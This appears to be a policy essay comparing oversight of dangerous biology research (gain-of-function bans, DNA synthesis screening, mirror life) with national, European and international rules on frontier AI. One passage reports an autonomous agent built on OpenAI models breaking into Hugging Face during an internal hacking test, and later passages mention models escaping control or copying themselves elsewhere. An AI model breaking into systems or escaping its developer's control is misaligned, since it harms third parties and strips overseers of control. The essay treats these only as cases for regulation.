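The last three deadlines come from the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July. It lists almost the same seven kinds of result as the 2012 policy, including greater transmissibility and resistance to treatment. But it applies to every pathogen, and the government will now refuse to fund such research if it could seriously harm society. The independent body will review borderline projects and advise the agencies, ideally within 90 days. It may audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work is not dangerous. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up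 to five years.

The suspensions of 2025 continue until agencies issue their guidance and set up the reviews. The government's slowness therefore holds up researchers' work, whereas under earlier policies a late rule usually left them free to carry on.

### Too strict or too loose

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the policy could prove too loose or too strict, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, said the policy was meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, and stopping those does little to prevent a pandemic because the disease spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

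In Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026), other specialists worry that the ban will leave the country less prepared for a pandemic. Altering a virus in the laboratory can show which natural mutations to watch for and whether existing vaccines would still work. Opponents of the riskiest experiments reply that the benefit is too small to justify the danger. In 2014 Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that one laboratory working for a year on a virulent, transmissible flu had between a 0.01% and a 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the possible death toll to get between 2,000 and 1.4 million expected deaths. Ron Fouchier, who led one of the bird flu experiments, answered that the safeguards in his laboratory made the risk negligible.

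Even the risk in the lower estimate would be hard to justify for an experiment that merely adds to general knowledge. But the estimate applies only to a few experiments on a few viruses, and most infectious disease research is far less risky. An oversight system should therefore stop a small number of projects and let the rest go ahead quickly.

A list of pathogens is easy for researchers to follow, but it omits anything its authors did not think of. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the ban, welcomes the broader approach for this reason in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026). But without a list, scientists have to guess what a reviewer will consider dangerous. The policy's test is whether experts would expect a harmful result "with a non-trivial likelihood", a phrase two reasonable experts could easily read differently. Published decisions would gradually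 make the standard clearer, and the review body must report on its recommendations every year.

The ban also has limited reach because it works through federal funding. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens is funded from other sources. A university that takes federal life sciences money must identify and report dangerous work that somebody else pays for, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. A company with no federal money has no duty to report anything. According to the policy, a full ban would need a new law.

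### Checking orders for DNA

Guarding samples of a virus is less useful if someone can build the virus from its published genetic sequence. In 2002 scientists at Stony Brook University built poliovirus this way, using DNA they had bought, and one of them described the work as a warning.

Companies that make DNA to order can use software to compare the requested sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, a specialist looks into who the customer is and what the DNA is for. The company can then refuse the order or report it to the FBI.

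Epstein and colleagues describe American policy on these checks as a series of reactive steps. In June 2006 a Guardian reporter had a small, deliberately harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. That summer seven companies formed a group to agree on common checks, and in December the government's advisory board recommended that federally funded scientists buy only from companies that followed them. Officials instead chose voluntary guidance, which they published in 2010, partly because they could revise it faster than a law. Missing knowledge was also a real reason for delay, because the National Academies had just found that nobody could tell from a sequence alone whether it would cause disease.

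Most large companies followed the guidance, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. The cost of making DNA has fallen sharply, but the cost of having specialists investigate a match has not. If checks cost an average of $10 per order, they add 2% to the price of a $500 order and 20% to a $50 one, so a company that skips them can undercut its rivals. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who works for a company that screens its orders, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". A single careless supplier can sell dangerous DNA that all the others would refuse to make.

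The Biden administration made DNA screening a condition of federal research funding in 2024, but let companies certify themselves. Trump revoked the order behind that rule in January 2025, then ordered a replacement in May. Ram (2026) reports in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that on 2 October 2026, companies were still preparing for a stricter stage of the old rule, due on 13 October, without the guidance the government had promised. The White House issued the replacement three weeks after that date.

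Under the new policy, federally funded researchers must buy DNA and machines for making it from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, and that new machines must not run any job that approved software has not cleared. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, 王 (2026) reports that the bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work. The rule takes full effect in October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board recommended something similar.

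Britain and the European Union have taken different approaches.

| Measure | Who must comply | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US policy (November 2026) | Researchers with federal life sciences money, and their suppliers | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| US bills S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Suppliers across the American market | Before Congress |
| UK guidance (October 2024) | Nobody, because it is voluntary | Published |
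| EU Biotech Act (proposed December 2025) | Every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The European proposal has the strongest penalties, with fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argue that an American law could also have wide effects abroad, because American customers buy 30 to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA and foreign companies would have to comply to sell to them. China and India have no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI have joined the industry's screening group.

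Mehta and Hopkins count 18 federal actions on DNA synthesis screening since 2022, compared with three between 2006 and 2018. Most of the 18 were bills, letters and strategy papers, which required nothing of companies. Congress has had an unusually easy opportunity to act because much of the industry wants a law. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking for one, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Large suppliers may also have a commercial motive for supporting a law, since small competitors would find the checks harder to afford. Free, government-tested software would reduce large suppliers' advantage without weakening the requirement.

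### When a dangerous sequence resembles nothing on the list

AI design tools make screening both more important and less reliable. They can help someone design a harmful sequence, which makes it more valuable to check designs before they become physical DNA. But they can also produce sequences that work like a known toxin without closely resembling it, and most screening software looks for resemblance. To address this, the new American policy has NIST maintain the standard for which sequences count as dangerous and regularly test whether the software detects them.

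The July policy on dangerous research is more lenient toward AI design than laboratory work. Unless they work with a foreign entity of concern, scientists may use federal money to design a pathogen on a computer, and the ban applies only when they propose to make it. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a White House group will monitor the field. This leniency protects much useful computing, and a design cannot infect anyone. However, once a scientist publishes a design, someone not bound by American funding rules could try to build it.

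How much AI helps an untrained person is still uncertain. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and RAND analysed a 2025 trial in which novices used chatbots in a real laboratory. They found that the chatbots often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A chatbot that does well on a written virology test evidently may not be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work. But the trial is weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which are considerably more capable. Gronvall regards screening as necessary but wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals, which would help against a pandemic of any origin.

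### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses left-handed amino acids to build proteins and right-handed sugars to build DNA. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not detect it, and the viruses and other predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it. It could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

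Nobody has built a mirror organism. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports an estimate that doing so could become possible in 10 to 30 years. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had worked towards making one, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should create one unless new evidence dispelled the danger. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* recounts that earlier enthusiasts had thought mirror life might be especially safe because it would not interact with ordinary life.

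Institutions responded quickly to the warning about mirror organisms. The British government's science office held an expert meeting within weeks, and Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the scientists' recommendations in September 2025. UNESCO's bioethics committee also discussed the risk that year, according to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards*. In July 2026, 19 months after the warning, the United States included mirror organisms in its funding ban. The time from first credible warning to first enforced restraint was shorter than for recombinant DNA, though the American ban covers only federally funded research.

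Restraint is probably easier with mirror organisms because hardly anyone has to give anything up. No company sells one, and few laboratories have the skills to work towards one, whereas laboratories, grants and careers already depend on gain-of-function research. Scientists can pursue most of the likely medical benefits with mirror molecules alone, which cannot reproduce. Imperiale and Casadevall (2026) conclude in *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* that the molecules are worth pursuing but that the risks of the organisms far outweigh their benefits. The category is also clear enough that regulators need no list of species. Military rivalry should be weaker too, since a government that released a mirror bacterium could not expect to protect its own people or crops.

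It is harder to decide where to stop, because research on mirror molecules could gradually supply the parts for a mirror cell. Banning only the final step would leave the earlier ones legal, but banning those too could block useful medicines. More evidence may not settle the matter in time. The British meeting's notes summarize this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma: "We won't understand many risks associated with mirror life unless it comes into being". As of September 2026, no government had banned the creation of mirror life by law.

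## Judging national and European law on advanced AI

Governments restrain dangerous biology partly through research funding. They have little of that leverage over advanced AI because private companies pay for most of the work, so restraining those companies takes either a law or their consent. The European Union passed a law, the White House settled for consent, and several American states and China wrote narrower rules.

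National and European laws on advanced AI protect against catastrophe only if they cover catastrophic harm, let officials check what developers tell them, and give someone the power to stop a release.

### A European law that began with uses

The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by what people used them for. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as choosing between job applicants or running a power grid. A chatbot only had to tell people they were talking to a machine. These categories were a poor fit for a model that could do thousands of different tasks.

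OpenAI released ChatGPT while Parliament and the member states were still working on the AI Act. Parliament responded by voting for duties on the models themselves. France, Germany and Italy resisted, partly to protect European start-ups, but the duties survived in a weaker form. Many of the dates below come from *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the European Parliament's research service.

| Date | Step |
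|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | Commission proposes the law |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| June 2023 | Parliament votes for duties on general-purpose models |
| December 2023 | Negotiators agree on the text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on a few uses apply |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply, without fines |
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules |
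| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules apply to stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules apply to AI inside products such as lifts and toys |

Every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it and publish a summary of its training data. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Their developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice from July 2025 lists four risks to examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but the Act's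 duties still apply to it.

Since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and ask the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For some products built on these models, the 2026 amendments add inspections and daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily revenue while a violation continues, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For a company with annual revenue of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day.

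The Act largely exempts military use, as well as research and testing before a model goes on the market. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The breach began in an internal test of hacking ability and involved an unreleased model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The European duties would probably not have applied to that model.

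The delays of 2025 and 2026 affected the older half of the Act, the rules on high-risk uses. Companies were waiting for technical standards, because the Act presumes that anyone who follows an official standard complies. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published the first standard in October 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the delay was "not about backing down from the rules". But TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027* mentions reports that large American and European companies had lobbied for easier rules, and that the US government had raised concerns.

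Missing standards explain the delay better than lobbying does, since the standards bodies had already missed both deadlines when the Commission proposed it. If lobbying had been the main cause, the amendments would probably have eased the duties on general-purpose models, because the companies with the most lobbyists build them. The amendments left those duties in place.

Europe has done fairly well by the measure proposed earlier, the time from the first warning that most specialists accepted to the first enforced restraint. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and company heads signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Europe gained the power to impose fines three years and two months later, a delay about as long as the one for recombinant DNA, although having that power does not yet amount to an enforced restraint.

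### Counting the doublings

AI also changed a great deal while Europe was legislating. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can do. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then fit a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

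According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The Commission made its proposal 63.4 months before it could fine the developer of a general-purpose model, so the number of doublings is

63.4 / 7 ≈ 9.1,

which makes the tasks about 500 times as long.

Progress has been faster since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, an analysis of the same data, puts growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. With the old rate until the end of 2023 and the new one afterwards, the sum is

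32.3 / 7 + 31.0 / 3.6 ≈ 13.2,

which makes the tasks more than 9,000 times as long.

| Interval | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings with the faster pace since 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal to entry into force | 39 | 5.6 | 6.6 |
| Proposal to fines for general-purpose models | 63 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| ChatGPT to fines for general-purpose models | 44 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Proposal to the last high-risk rules (2028) | 87 | 12.5 | 19.9 |

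Measured time horizons offer a check that does not depend on either rate. In METR's original study, GPT-3, the best-known model of early 2021, had a time horizon of about nine seconds. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. The time horizon therefore grew 4,800-fold, or about 12 doublings, six months before the fines begin, so the higher figure for the 63 months is probably more accurate.

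These data are less precise than the decimals suggest. METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about five hours, but its confidence interval extended to nearly 12, so the jump to 12 hours with the next model, ten weeks later, could be partly noise. The trend also depends somewhat on which tasks METR includes, and METR did not re-measure models from before 2023 with its new set. The last row of the table assumes that recent growth will continue until 2028, although the analysis that reports tenfold growth expects it to slow in 2026 or 2027.

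A model's danger also does not rise in proportion to its time horizon. A model that can write software for 12 hours might still be no better at helping to make a pathogen, and a fairly small improvement at a dangerous task could matter more than ten doublings of the time horizon on other tasks.

Laws also don't become obsolete as fast as the technology changes. A duty to look for serious risks and reduce them applies to a model of any ability. Provisions that depend on the state of the technology at one moment, such as the 2021 list of uses or a threshold in arithmetic operations, do become outdated. The drafters sensibly allowed the Commission to change its threshold without a new law and to add a model that falls below it.

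### American rules without an American law

President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. It required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. It gave nobody the power to stop a release. The order took effect much faster than the European law, but a new president could revoke it alone. President Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

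States then passed their own laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, meaning a plan for finding and managing catastrophic risks, and to report critical incidents to the state. It also protects employees who report dangers. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. According to Tam's *United States*, Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

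California and New York nearly adopted a stronger rule. Each state's legislature passed a bill forbidding developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so legislators in two large states evidently thought such a ban was workable. Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024, and Governor Kathy Hochul had the ban removed from New York's before it took effect. That left mostly a duty to publish and report. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on safety frameworks, which leading companies had already begun to publish voluntarily.

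In December 2025, the Trump administration tried to curb state AI laws through an executive order. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, and the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money from states whose laws conflicted with national policy (Edwards, 2026, *Executive Order Seeks to Challenge Restrictive State AI Laws*). In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft bill that would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years.

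Companies reasonably complain about fifty sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, points to state laws that require websites to check a visitor's age while restricting the information they need to do it. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, accepts that catastrophic risk is a federal matter but opposes broad limits on the states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes him as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Three years would be five doublings at METR's slower rate and ten at the faster one. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, thought the June draft was the best federal proposal so far but harmful on balance because it would override the states.

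Schruers's example concerns consumer services, and his argument is weaker for frontier AI. Few companies build frontier models, the state laws closely resemble one another, and a company can publish the same safety framework for all of them. Overriding these laws makes sense once a federal law does more than they do, but overriding them without such a law leaves a gap in regulation.

The administration's position changed in April 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. In June President Trump ordered a voluntary system for examining models before release. On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a one-page accord. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking and help with biological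 or chemical weapons. Each will have an internal team to check the monitoring, an outside auditor and a review by its board.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The companies promised to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The White House said the companies "will aim to" have a board committee review compliance by that date, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

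Because six rivals signed the accord together, each has less reason to fear falling behind the others than if it had made the promise alone. But the accord sets no penalty for breaking it, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too much. The December deadline will show whether the companies hire auditors, but an audit that delayed a release would be more useful evidence.

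### Three bills that could block a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government a way to block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
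| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Two Democrats and one Republican |
| Who examines the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Who could block it | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Department regulator, by refusing approval | Commerce Secretary |
| When | On finding an imminent catastrophic risk | Before release | Before release or internal use |
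| Main weakness | No binding federal safety standards | Every release has to wait for approval | Most measures start after 18 months |

The main difference between the bills is that if the government does nothing, the company has to wait under MONITOR but can go ahead under FRONTIER. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the emergency power in the July version of FRONTIER. A licensed verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless renewed with a fresh finding. The company could demand a hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and defying the order could cost $10 million a day.

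These safeguards protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but the word "imminent" could be a problem because evidence about a new model is often ambiguous, and a danger that might appear after six months of use may not qualify. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of damage in one incident, including one in which a model escapes its developer's control. This threshold is far below existential risk, so the definition would also cover the worst cases.

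FRONTIER applies to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the July version lets officials raise that threshold but does not mention lowering it. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the amount they need fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a dangerous model could fall below the threshold. The European approach handles this better because it lets officials add models individually.

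The SAFE AI draft goes furthest. It would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep humans meaningfully involved in AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the law would take effect 18 months after passage, a delay of between two and a half and five doublings.

A government that tests models also needs staff who can do the work. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) noted that the requirement in an earlier proposal would bind only as far as the federal testing centre could keep pace with releases. It counted roughly five frontier developers, few enough for the government to do the testing itself. If each releases six models a year, and a proper test takes ten people six weeks, the work comes to 1,800 person-weeks, or about 40 full-time staff. At $300,000 each, they would cost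 $12 million a year, which is very little for a government but more than the centre's whole current budget.

Another proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would not cover the event that inspired it. The Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, but it covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the breach began inside a test, with an unreleased model.

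FRONTIER went from draft to bill in seven weeks, which *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any subject. Progress after introduction has been slower. By mid-September, 11 other bills from the same package had passed a House committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process", according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

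Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will still need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes usually needed to pass a bill there. To override a presidential veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Any federal rules passed before 2029 will therefore most likely be ones he is willing to sign.

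### China's quick, narrow rules

China has regulated one kind of AI service at a time instead of passing a general law. Rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in an app, took effect in March 2022. Rules on deepfakes and other synthetic content, issued five days before ChatGPT came out, took effect in January 2023. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI, and the final version took effect on 15 August. Rules on labelling AI-generated content followed in September 2025.

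China had binding rules on chatbots eight and a half months after ChatGPT appeared. Europe's duties for general-purpose models began to apply after 32 months and became enforceable after 44. Chinese regulators moved faster partly because they can issue such rules without a vote in the legislature. They can also revise their proposals quickly. The April draft would have required companies to guarantee that their training data were accurate, but after criticism the final version required only effective steps to improve the data.

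In China, a company must pass a security assessment and register its service before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The regulator had registered 346 services by March 2025. Europe and the United States both lack such a working system of approval before release. But the system mainly protects the government's control of information. The 2023 rules forbid content that threatens the state or the socialist system, along with discrimination, violence and false information. They exempt research and services that the public in China cannot use, so a company could train a dangerous model and use it internally without registering it.

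Chinese officials do discuss catastrophic risk elsewhere. A national AI safety framework, revised in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of AI and that it could help someone make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. The framework is not legally binding, but it is evidence that Chinese regulators recognise these dangers, and they already have a registration system through which they could require tests for them.

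### Coverage, checks and the power to stop

| Rules | Do they cover catastrophic harm? | Can the state check a developer's claims? | Can the state stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models on the market | Yes, with documents and its own tests | Not beforehand, but it can seek withdrawal from the EU |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Barely, through incident reports and whistleblowers | No |
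| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Barely, mainly through incident reports | No |
| White House accord | Partly | No, the companies hire the auditors | No |
| China's binding rules | Hardly | Yes, for public services | Yes, for public services in China |

The government with the strongest power to stop a release has the binding rules that cover catastrophe least. The American states define catastrophic harm carefully but must trust most of what developers tell them. Europe does best overall, although its main power, withdrawing a model from sale, comes too late for some dangers. Withdrawal would stop most ordinary misuse, but it would not recall weights that the developer had already published or control a model that had copied itself elsewhere.

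European law also has limited reach. A company in California can withdraw a model from Europe and continue using it at home, and a pathogen or cyberattack created with that model could still reach Europe. In practice, only the countries where companies train their models can prevent a dangerous one from being built, so the absence of an American law is the largest gap in the table.

### Whether the laws came too early or cost too much

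Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 amendments were mostly cosmetic. The record partly supports this. The 2021 proposal needed a new chapter before it became law because its drafters had regulated only the AI they knew. The high-risk rules then came due before anyone had written the standards. Joerg Heidrich, a German technology lawyer, called the original deadline practically impossible to meet, according to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*.

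Complying with the Act costs money, but how much is disputed. The Commission's 2021 impact assessment put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify it, or 5% to 9% of the system's value in total. A company with no quality management system could spend another €193,000 to €330,000 setting one up, which is little for a bank but could bankrupt a start-up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that often opposes technology regulation, calculated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years. Researchers behind the Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had treated a worst case as typical. All these figures are forecasts made before the Act became law. Most of the high-risk rules have not yet taken effect, so nobody has measured what they cost.

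These costs also fall mainly on software for hiring, lending and similar uses, so they are a poor guide to the cost of reducing catastrophic risk, which few companies would have to pay. FRONTIER's strictest duties apply only to developers that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. If a company at that threshold employed 100 people on compliance at $500,000 each, it would spend $50 million a year, or about 1.5% of its annual AI budget. Waiting for a licence could cost much more. A company that expected to earn an extra $1 billion a month from a new model would lose that amount for each month of delay, which is a good argument for giving the regulator a deadline.

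The criticism that Europe acted too early is therefore convincing for the high-risk rules but weak for the rules on frontier models, which arrived after the models were in wide use and mostly require work that leading companies said they were already doing. Europe could still repeat its mistake, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write standards for general-purpose models, and the first standard for high-risk systems took more than three years to get.

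## Judging the international bodies that deal with AI

A government can stop its own companies from training a dangerous model, but it has no authority over foreign companies, and most countries have no frontier developers to regulate. Those countries depend on international bodies, more than a hundred of which now deal with AI. Of these, only the European Union can order a company to withdraw a model.

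### How researchers have mapped the field

Johannes Geith, a political scientist at Stockholm University, has done much of the counting of international AI institutions. His conference paper, *The Birth of the AI Regime Complex*, uses a new dataset to track their growth from 2015 to 2024. It describes the network by its scale, diversity, density and hierarchy, the usual measures for a regime complex. In 2025 Geith and his colleagues Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg released a fuller analysis that coded more than a hundred institutions. According to the summary in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, they found no hierarchy, a concentration in Europe and only a weak division of labour.

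Overlap of this kind would be useful if one body could take over when another failed. But many of these bodies publish principles, which can't replace an inspectorate however many sets there are. The mapping also covers how institutions relate to one another, not their aims, and it predates the newest ones.

The WAICO study, a draft from June 2026, tries to fill both gaps. Four of its five authors work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and its main subject is an organisation that China had proposed the year before. They coded 15 institutions and texts from public documents and placed each on two axes. One axis is breadth of membership, from 0 for a small club to 1 for a body open to every state. The other is what the body emphasises:

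orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety),

where each theme scores 0, 0.5 or 1. They separately gave a point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Body or text | Who may join | Breadth | Orientation | Formal structure (0 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | States in the region | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that share its values | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
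| Network of AI safety institutes | States that share its values | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |
| OECD principles | States that meet its standards | 0.50 | −1.0 | 4 |
| Bletchley summit | A club of states | 0.60 | −1.0 | 2 |
| UN Dialogue and scientific panel | Any state | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| UNESCO recommendation on ethics | Any state | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| WAICO, as proposed | Any state | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |

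Western-led bodies mostly admit states with similar values and concentrate on rights and safety. The African Union and the BRICS group of large emerging economies focus more on development but have limited memberships. Only WAICO and a Chinese declaration from 2023 were open to all and strongly emphasised sovereignty and development. The study concludes that a second centre of AI governance is forming, and that WAICO would be the first permanent organisation built around it.

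The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they did not test whether other coders would agree. They also scored WAICO from a founding statement and several of its competitors from negotiated legal texts, which tend to be more specific. The formula is a bigger problem for anyone concerned with catastrophe. A text that fully emphasised all five themes would score 3 − 2 = +1, and so would one that emphasised only development and never mentioned safety. The formula also counts safety and rights together, so a treaty against biased algorithms can score the same as an agreement to test for loss of control. The map is a good guide to which states are comfortable in which bodies, but it does not show which bodies would reduce the risk of a disaster.

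### What the older bodies can do

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted principles on AI in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under these principles, which are not legally binding, AI should be safe, transparent and accountable. The principles have mainly influenced vocabulary, since the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. The OECD also keeps a database of AI incidents, which could be valuable if developers reported near misses to it.

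The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, went further and wrote a treaty. It opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024 as the first legally binding international agreement on AI, according to JURIST's *Council of Europe opens world's first global AI treaty for signature* (2024). States that ratify it must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which could help somebody who loses a benefit because of a faulty algorithm. But the treaty excludes national defence and lets states exempt their national security work, so it may not cover the most dangerous government systems.

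Catastrophic risk got more attention at a series of summits. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to set limits on the risk they would accept and not to release a model that exceeded them. California later made it compulsory to publish a plan of this kind, so a voluntary promise can prepare the way for a law.

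The summits then moved away from safety. The first was called the AI Safety Summit, but Paris hosted an "Action" summit in February 2025 and New Delhi an "Impact" summit in February 2026. In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. GIGA (2025), a German research institute, argues that the meeting revealed fundamental disagreements, with many states putting AI sovereignty and market dominance ahead of global rules based on human rights. The gap between summits also grew from six months to nine, then twelve, while the technology was speeding up.

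The network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 with nine countries and the European Union. Its members compare testing methods and have run joint tests, so it does more practical safety work than any summit. It also has the narrowest membership of the 15 bodies in the WAICO study and does not include China. The network has no access to models beyond what companies grant its members. It also depends on its members' capacity, and the American institute is small and still has no permanent director.

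### China's new organisation

Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that WAICO is an independent organisation outside the United Nations system, but that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the ceremony. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By mid-August, 38 countries had signed.

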